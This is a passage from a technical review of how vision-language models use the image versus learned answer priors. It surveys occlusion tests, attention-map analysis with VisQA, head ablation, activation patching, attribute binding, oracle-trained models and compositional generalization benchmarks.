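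These models evidently rely on the relevant text when they answer such questions, because an invoice number or a date is hard to guess from the rest of the page. *AnswerMap* (2026) found something similar for text in photographs. It used a probe to locate the region that mattered to Qwen3-VL-4B's answer. Deleting that region broke 53.4% of the answers, compared with 8.2% for a random region of the same size. On GQA, deleting the probe's region broke answers about five times as often as deleting a random one. In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026), pixelating the objects that people had marked as evidence also reduced accuracy far more than pixelating other objects.

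Models depend less on the relevant region when the surroundings suggest the answer. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked models whether a named object was present in photographs that contained it. They then blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out the whole box around it, or replaced the object with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. After a replacement, the correct answer is always "no".

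| Model | Original | Shape hidden | Box hidden | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |

A model that answers "yes" after the object's shape is blacked out may still be relying on the image. A black silhouette on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove, and a stronger model may be better at inferring this, which could explain why the larger Qwen model answered "yes" more often than the smaller one. Hiding the whole box removes the outline, and "yes" answers became less common. The replacements are stronger evidence of a grounding failure, because the larger Qwen model still answered "yes" 35% of the time when the picture showed a different object in place of the original. However, some photographs may have contained a second example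 of the original object, the same difficulty as with the football jerseys.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the relevant region of the image and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they do not change. Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question if the divergence is below 0.05. For example, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% would be just above that threshold. Across six models and three benchmarks, the models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of the questions. In a check with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left only 6% of questions below the threshold, so that model was using the image.

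Zhang argues that the information reaches the model but does not affect the answer. On 83 questions where Qwen3-VL was insensitive to blurring, a simple classifier using each model's vision encoder correctly identified whether the image was blurred 72% to 79% of the time, but the most probable token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person would also notice that a bus was blurred and still answer that there was a bus. Insensitivity did not reliably predict errors. Qwen3-VL made more mistakes on the questions where blurring mattered least on one benchmark, but fewer on another. Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, so the effect seems to depend partly on the questions.

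Some newer benchmarks require a model to mark the part of the image that supports its answer. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores for the answer and the marked region so that a good answer cannot make up for a badly marked region, and even the strongest systems did poorly. The marked region helps people check an answer, but a model could guess the answer first and then mark the right object. To show that the answer depends on the marked region, researchers still have to alter that region and see whether the answer changes.

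Testing whether answers depend on the relevant part of an image is easier with models that zoom in, because a researcher can replace the crop that the model selects. *VisualNeedle* (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on crowded scenes. Black or blurred crops removed much of the benefit of zooming. With random crops, the models scored 23.67% and 25.67%, higher than without the zoom tool but lower than with the crops they had selected. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) found that boxes around the relevant regions helped Qwen3-VL-4B, while random boxes hurt it. Forgetting the training priors cannot explain these differences, because the substitutions change what a trained model receives while it is answering, whereas the random guidance of 2020 changed what a model learned.

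## Evidence from attention maps and changes inside the model

Changing the image can show that an answer depends on the banana, but not how the model uses the banana to reach that answer. Researchers with access to the model's internals can investigate this by reading the attention weights, which record how strongly each word or object draws on the others, or by altering values inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

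### Reading attention maps with VisQA

Jaunet and colleagues built VisQA to examine single answers, mainly through attention weights. Their working hypothesis is that these weights reveal whether a model is reasoning or exploiting a bias. VisQA displays each attention head's weights as a map. Each row shows how attention from one item, such as the word "knife", is spread over the other words or the detected objects.

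The small LXMERT variant examined with VisQA produces 136 attention maps for every question. VisQA gives each map a k-number to help users decide which to open. The k-number of a single row is the smallest share of items whose weights add up to at least 90%. Suppose the word "knife" can attend to 36 objects, and its four largest weights are 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.06. These add up to 0.91, so the k-number is 4/36, or 11%. If all 36 weights were equal, it would take 33 objects to reach 90%, and the k-number would be 92%. VisQA combines the k-numbers of a map's rows by taking their minimum, median or maximum, then colours the head according to whether the result is below 12%, 25%, 50% or 99%.

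A low k-number means that a head is focused, but possibly on the wrong thing. A head that links "knife" to a single orange gets the same k-number as one that links it to the knife. The median k-number can also be high for a head in which only a few words have focused attention.

In the knife example from the section on rare answers, the model wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the knife was in the top part of the photo, although "no" is the more common answer. Using VisQA, Jaunet and colleagues found that the detector had produced no box for the knife. They then searched the attention maps for a head that linked the word "knife" to the right place, but found none. One head spread the word's attention over many objects, mostly fruit. A second version of the model, trained starting from an oracle model's weights, linked "knife" to two boxes labelled as handles and correctly answered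 "no".

The evidence that the box is missing comes from the detector's output rather than an attention map. The maps do show that the first model had found no substitute for the knife, but they don't explain why it answered "yes", and Jaunet and colleagues leave that question open.

### Six experts and a proxy for bias

Jaunet and colleagues tested VisQA with six deep learning experts who had not worked on it. Each expert examined six examples with the model's answers hidden, in a session of about two hours. The experts predicted whether the model would answer correctly with about 75% accuracy, and predicted the answer itself with 61% accuracy. When they judged whether the model was exploiting a bias, their precision was 75%, which Jaunet and colleagues compare with 50% for random guessing.

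However, nobody knew which answers came from bias. Jaunet and colleagues inferred this from how rare each answer was, so the 75% measures agreement with a proxy. An expert who correctly blamed the detector for a frequent wrong answer could have been marked wrong. VisQA also normally displays how common each possible answer is, which would help an expert match a frequency-based label without reading any attention maps.

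The study is also small, with at most 36 judgements on each question. Jaunet and colleagues chose the examples partly by using VisQA to estimate whether the model was biased, which may have favoured cases where the maps look clear. No comparison group saw the same questions and the same detected objects without the maps, so the study can't show how much the maps helped.

### Switching heads off

VisQA users can also switch off a head by making it spread its attention evenly, so that every item receives a plain average of the others. This gives better evidence because it changes the model.

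In one of the experts' examples, the model answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" although the picture had no knives. It correctly answered "no" when asked only about knives and when the question mentioned pizzas first, as if it ignored whatever came before "and". The maps showed little attention to "and", but 19 heads focused on "both". With those heads switched off, the model answered "no" in either order.

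Jaunet and colleagues then switched off the 19 heads for all 34 questions in their evaluation set that contained "and". Accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, and from 64% to 74% when the two words around "and" were swapped. The first increase is a net gain of five correct answers. Even if switching off the heads corrected five answers and introduced no errors, five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. Switching off 19 other heads would have been a useful control, because if most of the errors were a wrong "yes", anything that pushed the model towards "no" could have raised its accuracy.

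Two single examples suggest that a model relies more on its prior when it loses visual information. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", the model correctly answered "yes", which is rare for this kind of question. When Jaunet and colleagues switched off the four heads in the first layer that links words to objects, the answer became "no", the most frequent one. In another picture, a woman was holding a hair dryer that the detector had missed, and the model answered "remote control", which is not among the ten most common answers to that question. Some heads had linked "woman" and "holding" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob". With those heads off, the model answered "cell phone", which is more common. The first answer therefore seems to have come from misleading surroundings rather than the prior.

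### Whether attention explains an answer

VisQA's hypothesis was already controversial. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks that process text. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the prediction. Different weights should also lead to different predictions. Neither was consistently true. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting a word was only about 0.3. In one negative review, attention fell largely on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

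Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights separately for each review, whereas a real model computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model. So they trained whole models to match the original model's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original's. This worked on film reviews, where one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original.

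But the original weights were more informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processes every word separately. The network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original model had evidently learned something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that researchers looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

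They also recommend checking whether a model needs its learned attention weights. On a news classification task, replacing these weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could hardly explain the predictions. Switching off an attention head in VisQA does the same check on a smaller scale.

This suggests using VisQA's maps to form a hypothesis and switching off heads to test it. The text models had a single attention layer, so the results don't carry over exactly to a transformer. A transformer's maps are in some ways harder to read. After several layers, the vector for a table may contain information about the knife lying on it, so attention to the table could be a way of using information about the knife. A large weight also doesn't show whether an item counts for or against the answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through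 Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation must get this right.

### Testing explanations on a known shortcut

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, needed no proxy because they trained a model to use a shortcut they chose. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. They trained the same type of model on two training sets. In one, every red square is in the region the question asks about, so a model can answer correctly by counting all the red squares and ignoring the blue circle. In the other, there are red squares elsewhere too.

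The shortcut model scored 100% on its own kind of data and 49% on the other kind. Its accuracy fell to 8% on questions with two reference objects, where it had to identify everything by both shape and colour, but stayed at 100% on questions without a spatial relation. These results are strong evidence that it ignores position. The evidence that the other model reasons is weaker, because its high accuracy rules out only the shortcuts that Belsare and colleagues removed.

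They then applied several explanation methods to both models. MultiViz, which highlights influential parts of the image, put about 44% of its weight on the relevant objects for each model, so its results did not distinguish them. MultiSHAP, which estimates how much pairs of words and image regions contribute together, put 69% there for the shortcut model and 62% for the model trained without the shortcut. In the shortcut model's own images, the red squares it counts are also the correct targets, so a faithful explanation should highlight them, although Belsare and colleagues treat the higher figure as a failure. MultiSHAP also highlighted red squares in the wrong region for the model trained without the shortcut. This is a clearer weakness, although a model may have to check those squares before excluding them.

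The additive projection described earlier attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to combining the question with the image. Counting red squares requires such a combination, as many shortcuts do, although Belsare and colleagues call this result a hallucination.

Belsare and colleagues did not test attention maps. A study that gave experts VisQA and a pair of models like these would show whether the experts can recognise a shortcut known to be present.

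### Swapping activations

Activation patching is a more direct way to find out what a part of a model does. Researchers run the model on one input and store its activations, the intermediate values it computes. They then run it on a second input, replacing one component's activation with the stored value. If the two inputs differ in only one respect and the answer changes to match the first input, the component carries information about that difference, and the model uses it.

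*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* swaps activations between its two questions about the same recoloured object, such as the blue strawberry. Let D be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The effect of a swap is

R = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target),

where the source is the run that supplies the activation and the target is the run that receives it. Suppose D is 3 when the question is about the usual colour and −5 when it is about the colour shown. If moving one head's activation from the second run into the first lowers D from 3 to 1, then R = (1 − 3)/(−5 − 3) = 0.25, so this one head accounts for a quarter of the difference.

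In five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads stood out on this measure. A swap can show that a component affects the answer, but not that the model needs it. To test that, the researchers zeroed the heads that promoted the switch between the two answers. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour shown. The models could therefore name the colour in a picture without the heads they needed to recall the usual colour.

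This is encouraging, but the experiment included only objects for which the model had answered both questions correctly. It therefore left out the cases most relevant to bias exploitation, in which a model is asked about the picture and answers with the object's usual colour. The contrast between the two kinds of answer was also weaker when the researchers chose heads by changing the image instead of the question. Removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the colour shown.

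The results also show that attention maps can miss a model's switch from the image to prior knowledge. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the important heads gave less attention to the image when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the heads mattered just as much, but the share of their attention that went to the image hardly changed when the model made this switch.

Changing attention weights can change answers. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) strengthened attention in heads associated with stored facts and weakened it in heads associated with unusual images, which raised the share of LLaVA-NeXT's answers that followed stored facts to 74%. *V-SEAM* (2025) extended activation patching to images with an edited object, attribute or relation. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a few heads carry most of the information needed to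 locate objects in LLaVA and InternVL.

### How models bind attributes to objects

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a model must keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this binding, and any procedure that manipulates objects needs it.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model from 2024, retrieves an object's features in two steps. Attention heads around layers 18 to 21 compute the position of the object being asked about, and heads in later layers use that position to retrieve its features. To test this, they altered the keys, the vectors that attention uses to score each image patch. They measured the average difference between the keys at two positions, A and B, then added it to the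 keys at A and subtracted it from those at B. They left the picture and the question unchanged, but when asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the shape at B. This happened 93% to 99% of the time when they altered the keys in the layers that contain the retrieval heads.

They also used the two steps to explain errors. In a grid of 16 objects, the model described a missing object correctly 79% of the time when the objects had distinct colours and shapes, but only 59% when they shared many of them. Its internal record of position was also weaker when the objects shared features. Replacing the relevant activation in these harder scenes with an average from the easier ones raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. The replacement in effect gives the model the right position, so the gain shows that the later step can still work once the position is clear. *Binding Visual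 Features Point by Point* (2026) traces similar errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to interference between objects that share a feature. None of these errors requires an answer prior, so wrong answers can come from confusing two objects as well as from bias or poor perception.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, separated position from colour more clearly. Suppose one picture shows a row of three squares, red on the left and blue on the right, and the question is about the left square. A second picture has other colours, and its question is about the right square, which is black. Cui and colleagues copied the activation at the last word of the second question into the model's run on the first picture and question, one layer at a time.

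| Layer of the swap | Answer in the first run | What the swap transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | "red" | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | "blue" | The position, "on the right" |
| 23–27 | "black" | The colour itself |

The answer "blue" is the most informative result because it is not correct for either question. The model must have received only the position from the second run and then looked up the colour at that position in the first picture.

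Most of the position information came from the vision encoder, and it was spread over strips of background as well as the objects. Swapping only the patches that contained the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole strips did. So when a map shows attention to empty background, the model may be using information about a nearby object. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position information, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, because the language model rebuilt some of that information. Such rebuilding also makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove attention heads, since a model may normally use a component but still work without it.

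The mechanism seems to matter in ordinary photographs too. Strengthening the position signal corrected 40% of a small Gemma 3 model's errors about spatial relations and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's. Random changes of the same kind corrected 10% and 13%, respectively.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, used swaps to distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers on familiar data. Their task lists coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", assigns an item to each shape, and asks which item goes with red. A model can use content, going from red to circle to the circle's item, or it can use position, matching slot numbers because "red" and "circle" were both in the first slot of the list. They built pairs of inputs for which the two mechanisms would give different answers after a swap.

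A small transformer trained only on text relied on matching slots. Its accuracy was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. After further training with pictures of the shapes, it mostly matched content, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%. Some of the gain may have come from practice with longer inputs, since padding the text with meaningless tokens raised accuracy to 57.5% without pictures. All the full-sized models tested used a mixture of slot and content matching, but the Qwen vision-language models relied more on content than their text-only counterparts did.

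Buzeta and colleagues call matching by position a shortcut, whereas Assouel and colleagues describe their position markers as symbol-like, but the two descriptions are compatible. Position is a good way to identify an object in a picture, since two objects rarely occupy the same place, but slot numbers stopped working when the lists grew longer. Researchers therefore can't tell from the internal pattern alone whether a mechanism is a shortcut, and also have to know when it fails.

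### What would count as manipulating objects

The working definition of correct reasoning requires a model to manipulate words and visual objects algebraically. Inside a model, this would presumably involve a marker that stands for one object whatever its colour or shape, and operations that work the same way on any marker. Changing the marker should then change the answer predictably. The position markers in Qwen2-VL-7B largely fit this description in simple scenes. They also meet Yetman's conditions for representation, since they carry information that the model uses and that causally affects its answers.

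The model uses the markers for fairly simple tasks in these experiments. Finding a shape and reading its colour corresponds to one *find* operation and a lookup, and "left of" adds a relation. The earlier question, whether the banana is the same colour as the apple on the right, needs a longer chain of operations. The experiments do not trace a chain that long, and a model that handles single lookups this way might still answer longer questions by a shortcut.

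Finding such a mechanism also doesn't rule out the influence of a prior. Suppose a model's score for "green" minus its score for "yellow" is v − 3, where v comes from the banana's colour in the picture and −3 comes from the prior. If v is 6 for a clear green banana and −6 for a clear yellow one, the totals are 3 and −9, and the model answers both correctly. Swapping v between the two pictures would change the answer every time, so the model would pass the test perfectly. But in poor light, v might be only 2 for a green banana, which makes the total −1, and the model would answer "yellow".

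The binding experiments could easily miss a prior of this kind because they mostly used coloured shapes, which have no usual colour. Removing the heads that recall usual colours had little effect on answers about the colour shown, but a prior can shift the scores without changing the answer. In the example, "yellow" leads by 9 for the yellow banana, while "green" leads by only 3 for the green one, so comparing the scores would reveal the prior even in clear pictures. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* proposes a related experiment that pairs each of the two questions with both the ordinary and the recoloured image, to separate the effect of the question from that of the conflict between picture and knowledge.

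There is some evidence that both the picture and prior knowledge influence a model while it computes a single answer. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tracked the preferred answer from layer to layer as models processed pictures that contradict common knowledge. The models often switched between the colour in the picture and the usual colour, and they often settled on the colour in the picture.

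## Evidence from models trained under controlled conditions

Swapping activations can show how a trained model reaches an answer, but not why it learned to answer that way. To investigate this, researchers train models that differ in one chosen respect, such as the quality of their visual input, the combinations in their training data, or the presence of a shortcut that works only during training.

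### The same model with perfect visual input

In their 2021 study of how far reasoning patterns transfer, Kervadec and colleagues suspected that poor object detection is the main reason VQA models learn to exploit biases. To test this, they trained one version of the small LXMERT variant on the usual detector output and another, the oracle model, on GQA's human annotations of every object in the picture, including those irrelevant to the question.

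They then plotted accuracy against how common the correct answer was. On the rarest answers, the oracle scored about 80% and the ordinary model about 20%. The ordinary model improved sharply as answers became more common, while the oracle's accuracy changed much less. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the oracle is closer to a real reasoning process, though they admit they have "no formal proof". In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in Visual Question Answering?*, a poster about the same study, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues make the weaker claim that shortcut learning is "in part" due to imperfect vision.

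The oracle's task is also much easier. GQA's questions and answers come from the same annotations that the oracle receives, so it can answer a question about the colour of a mug by finding the mug's entry and reading off the colour. The model still has to pick the right entry, which does test whether it can combine words and objects. However, annotations can create new shortcuts. If the annotators recorded a colour for only one object in a picture, a model could answer any colour question about that picture by reporting that colour, and it would be right about blue roses as often as red ones.

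### Clear evidence makes the prior harmless

A flat accuracy curve doesn't show that the oracle has stopped using the prior. In the earlier banana example, Bayes' rule with the same prior favoured "yellow" for a greenish banana in poor light but "green" in good light. Suppose green bananas look greenish, and yellow ones yellowish, 99% of the time in a clear view. The probability that a greenish banana is yellow is then only about 0.08. Over many bananas, the reasoner's accuracy is as follows.

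| View | Accuracy on yellow bananas | Accuracy on green bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Poor light | 100% | 0% |
| Clear | 99% | 99% |

The first row resembles the ordinary model's steep curve and the second resembles the oracle's flat one, even though both use the same prior and the same rule for combining it with the evidence. The oracle's curve therefore fits two explanations equally well. The oracle may have learned a different method from the ordinary model, or it may use the same method with evidence strong enough to outweigh the prior nearly every time.

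These explanations make different predictions for weaker evidence. The reasoner in the example answers "green" only if the evidence favours green by more than the prior favours yellow. A clear view favours green by 99 to 1, so the reasoner answers "green" when the prior favours yellow by 9 to 1. If only one banana in 200 were green, the prior would be 199 to 1 and the reasoner would answer "yellow" even in good light. Researchers could test the oracle by replacing an object's colour label with a mixture of yellow and green. If the oracle needed more green in the mixture to answer "green" for a banana than for an apple, it would still be using the prior.

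The oracle also has better input during both training and testing, so the comparison can't show whether poor vision prevents a model from learning to reason or only prevents a model that has learned to reason from answering correctly.

### How the oracle's attention varied

Kervadec and colleagues looked for a difference in method by comparing the attention heads' k-numbers, which measure how widely attention is spread, across 54 operations that GQA questions require, such as filtering by colour. The k-numbers of many of the oracle's heads changed with the question. In one layer, for example, four heads each focused their attention for some questions and spread it out for others. When the question required choosing a colour, three of them focused on a few items and the fourth spread its attention almost evenly. Questions about general properties of a scene, such as the weather, tended to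 go with spread-out attention.

They then described each model's behaviour on each question by the k-numbers of all 80 heads that relate words to objects or objects to words. Questions that required similar operations produced similar patterns in the oracle, while the patterns in the ordinary model were much more mixed.

This is some evidence that the oracle adapts its processing to the task, but Kervadec and colleagues point out that k-numbers don't show what a head focuses on. Unreliable input could also blur the patterns even if the model's method stayed the same. If a detector reports three possible mugs, a model that reasons correctly may spread its attention over all three.

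To find out which attention heads the oracle needed, they made all heads of a given type spread their attention evenly and measured accuracy on GQA's validation questions.

| Heads made to attend evenly | Oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Words drawing on words | 37.9% |
| Objects drawing on objects | 91.4% |
| Words drawing on objects | 52.8% |
| Objects drawing on words | 68.1% |

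Kervadec and colleagues write that the oracle's performance hardly drops when they alter the attention heads that carry information from words to objects, but their figures show a fall of 23.4 points. Accidentally swapping the last two rows would not explain this discrepancy, since both show large falls. The results support their broader conclusion that most of the processing happens in the word vectors, but the objects also seem to need information from the question.

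The design of the model partly explains this pattern. The model predicts the answer from a marker in the text, so visual information has to reach the text side. The heads that relate objects to each other already spread their attention almost evenly in the oracle, so forcing them to do so changed little. The model may still use the averages these heads compute, even though it doesn't need their attention weights.

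In another test, the researchers altered random selections of attention heads. The oracle's accuracy fell early on questions that involve verifying something or combining two conditions with "and", but on questions that involve choosing or filtering it fell only after they altered many heads. The ordinary model's accuracy fell in much the same way on all question types. This suggests that the oracle's heads were more specialised, as one would expect if it had learned separate operations, though specialised heads could also implement a separate shortcut for each type of question.

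### Transferring what the oracle learned

Nobody can use an oracle on new photographs, because it needs human annotations. Kervadec and colleagues therefore tried to pass on its abilities to an ordinary model, a method they call oracle transfer:

1. Train the oracle on GQA's annotated objects.
2. Start a new model from the oracle's weights, apart from the first visual layers, which start from random values because the detector's output has a different format.
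3. Optionally, give the new model the large-scale pretraining used for LXMERT.
4. Train it on GQA questions with the detector's output.

Transfer raised tail accuracy on GQA-OOD from 42.9% to 48.5% without the optional pretraining, but only from 47.5% to 48.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Kervadec et al. repeated the experiment for their follow-up, transfer without pretraining helped nearly as much, raising accuracy to 48.2%. With pretraining, the transferred model (47.1%) did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

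The transfer experiment avoids one weakness of the original comparison, because both models receive detector output at test time. The gain must therefore come from training, which suggests that noisy input makes it harder to learn good methods. But the gain is small compared with the gap of about 60 points between the oracle and the ordinary model on the rarest answers. Although those figures come from a different set of questions, most of the oracle's advantage clearly depended on having good input during testing. The transferred model was also trained for an additional stage with human annotations, which might have helped in ways unrelated to reasoning.

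In the follow-up, accuracy on frequent answers rose by 5.1 points, about as much as on rare ones. By the rough calculation used earlier for LXMERT, the share of questions the model worked out rather than guessed would rise from about a quarter to a little under a third. Better object recognition could produce the same improvement. In one example, the detector had labelled a fork as a knife, but the transferred model still linked the word "fork" to the right object, while the ordinary model did not.

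Kervadec et al. also tested which parts of a question's program a model benefits from learning to predict. Without the oracle or large-scale pretraining, tail accuracy on the validation set was 46.9% when the model did not have to predict the program, 46.5% when it had to predict only the operations, and 47.3% when it also had to predict which words and earlier results those operations used. Accuracy reached 49.9% when the model also had to identify the relevant objects. These models apparently had less trouble choosing operations than finding the right objects to apply them to.

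### Known words in new combinations

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested models that scored 97–99% on CLEVR's pictures of coloured blocks. It kept the pictures the same and changed only how the questions combined familiar phrases. Since the pictures were easy for these models, they should do well on the new questions if poor vision is the only obstacle.

Some CLEVR questions ask about an object "that is the same size as the brown cube", and others compare the colours of two objects, but none puts a phrase about matching sizes inside a comparison. CLOSURE does this when it asks, for example, whether the other rubber object of the same size as the grey cylinder has the same colour as the tiny shiny block. CLOSURE has seven tests of 3,600 questions each, which use matching phrases in contexts where CLEVR's training questions never do.

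The table gives the accuracy on three of these tests of five models, none of which was trained on the new combinations. FiLM and MAC are neural networks that use the question to guide how they process the picture. NS-VQA translates the question into a program and runs it on a description of the scene. The last two models assemble learned modules according to a program, and in these tests they received the correct program.

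| Model | Comparison (yes/no) | Counting with "or" | Property with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | 65.3 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| NS-VQA | 96.1 | 69.5 | 33.3 |
| Tensor-NMN | 90.7 | 44.8 | 64.9 |
| Vector-NMN | 98.5 | 91.5 | 86.3 |

Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so MAC's 65.3% would mean that it worked out only about 31% of the comparisons and guessed the rest. All the models did well on one of the seven tests, in which the matching phrase contains a description of position, so not every new combination is difficult.

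The results for NS-VQA pose a problem for the procedural definition of correct reasoning. The model answers questions through explicit steps such as find and filter. These steps are reliable, but it fails on many new questions because its learned component writes the wrong program. Tensor-NMN, the program-based model from 2017 described earlier, fails even with the right program, because its modules learned to work together in the arrangements seen in training and did not always work in others. Vector-NMN, designed by Bahdanau and colleagues, passes a much smaller summary from one module to the next and generalised far better. A model can therefore compose operations but still depend on having seen the same combinations in training.

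The results also varied widely between training runs. NS-VQA's standard deviation on the counting test was 28 points, although its ordinary CLEVR accuracy was almost perfect. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

A few examples often corrected the failures. After further training that included 36 examples of each new type, with their programs, NS-VQA answered nearly every question in all seven tests correctly. MAC improved from 65.3% to 80.7% on comparisons and from 63.7% to 93% on the "and" questions. The models were evidently capable of answering such questions, but the original training did little to favor the general rule over one that covered only the combinations in CLEVR.

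CLOSURE changes the questions, while CoGenT, which comes with CLEVR, changes the pictures. CoGenT limits the colours of cubes and cylinders in training, then swaps the limits between the two shapes in the test. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, many models with nearly perfect CLEVR scores did substantially worse on CoGenT.

### Perfect input and new objects

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, combined an oracle with a test on new objects. In one of their three computer-generated worlds, shape, size and material combine to give 192 possible objects. They reserved 20% of these for the test and trained models on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. Every shape, size and material in the test also appeared in training, but never in the same combination.

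Their oracle received the true properties of every visible object. It was nearly perfect on familiar objects whichever set it was trained on. On new objects, it scored close to 100% after training on the most varied set but struggled to reach 80% after training on the least varied one. Noisy input cannot explain this gap. Kervadec and colleagues found that their oracle coped with rare answers, but this one struggled with combinations that were missing from training altogether.

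The same pattern held for a transformer that received images through DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder. The larger version scored 85.4% on new objects after the most varied training, 70.3% after the middle set and 55.4% after the least varied, although all three sets had the same number of images. Accuracy on familiar objects rose as variety fell, because there were fewer combinations to learn, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary test, which uses familiar objects, would have preferred the least varied set.

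Kapl and colleagues also represented each picture as seven vectors, trained to separate its objects, instead of 256 patches. This should help if reasoning means manipulating objects. It raised a small model's accuracy on new objects by 5.6 to 12.3 points in the world described above, but made little difference to a larger model in the hardest setting. Separating objects seems to make the right rule easier to learn without guaranteeing that a model will learn it.

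Variety in the training data also mattered in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), where vision models trained from scratch handled new combinations better after seeing more varied combinations, but not after seeing more images of the same ones. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models on tests of compositional generalization, and an architecture designed for it improved accuracy by 23.43% over their baselines. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), every pretrained model struggled to combine relations with objects reliably, though some matched colours to objects fairly well.

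### Planting a shortcut

A researcher who plants a shortcut in the training data knows in advance the correct rule and what the shortcut would predict. Belsare and colleagues did this with coloured grids to test explanation methods. Similar experiments now use vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) paired each task with a particular camera viewpoint in training and broke the pairing in the test. A robot that has learned the shortcut performs the task previously paired with the viewpoint instead of following the instruction. One version of the model never completed the instructed task and scored 0.65 on a measure of reliance on the shortcut (lower is better). The model relied on the picture and neglected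 the words, which is the reverse of the usual problem in VQA.

Pretraining can make the right rule easier or harder for a model to learn from the same examples. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that robot models built on different vision-language models differed substantially in how readily they learned planted shortcuts. The shortcut affected the early layers of all the models, but in some, later layers used the instruction to correct it. A training method that discourages the model from encoding the shortcut often removed the problem.

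### Training without the pictures

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) used a similar approach to study reinforcement learning, in which a vision-language model receives the same reward for a correct answer whether it read the answer from the picture or guessed it. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, the researchers replaced every training image with a plain grey one and then tested the models with the real diagrams. A model with 3 billion parameters still achieved about half the improvement it gained from training with real images, and one with 7 billion achieved nearly four fifths.

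Most of the larger model's gain therefore did not depend on seeing diagrams during training. The model may still have used diagrams in the test, applying improved geometry skills to those it could already read. But the result undermines the assumption that a higher score after such training means better use of images. Long training with real images could even make models worse at locating and reading things in a picture while their benchmark scores stayed high, an effect the paper calls "grounding corrosion". *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) links whether visual shortcuts form or reverse in this kind of training to the strength of the reward.

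### From synthetic scenes to photographs

Researchers control these experiments by restricting what the pictures and questions contain, which also limits how far the results apply to photographs. CLEVR's blocks have no usual colour, so a failure on CLOSURE shows dependence on familiar combinations rather than on an answer prior. In the coloured grids, the planted shortcut was right for every training example, so nothing in training discouraged it. A prior that bananas are yellow is wrong whenever a green one appears, so training discourages it at least somewhat. GQA uses real photographs, but its questions are built from templates, and Kervadec and colleagues caution that their conclusions might need further experiments in more natural settings.

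Varied data is also harder to obtain outside a synthetic world. Kapl and colleagues could show a model 80% of all possible objects, but *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* points out that many plausible combinations are rare or absent even in LAION-400M.

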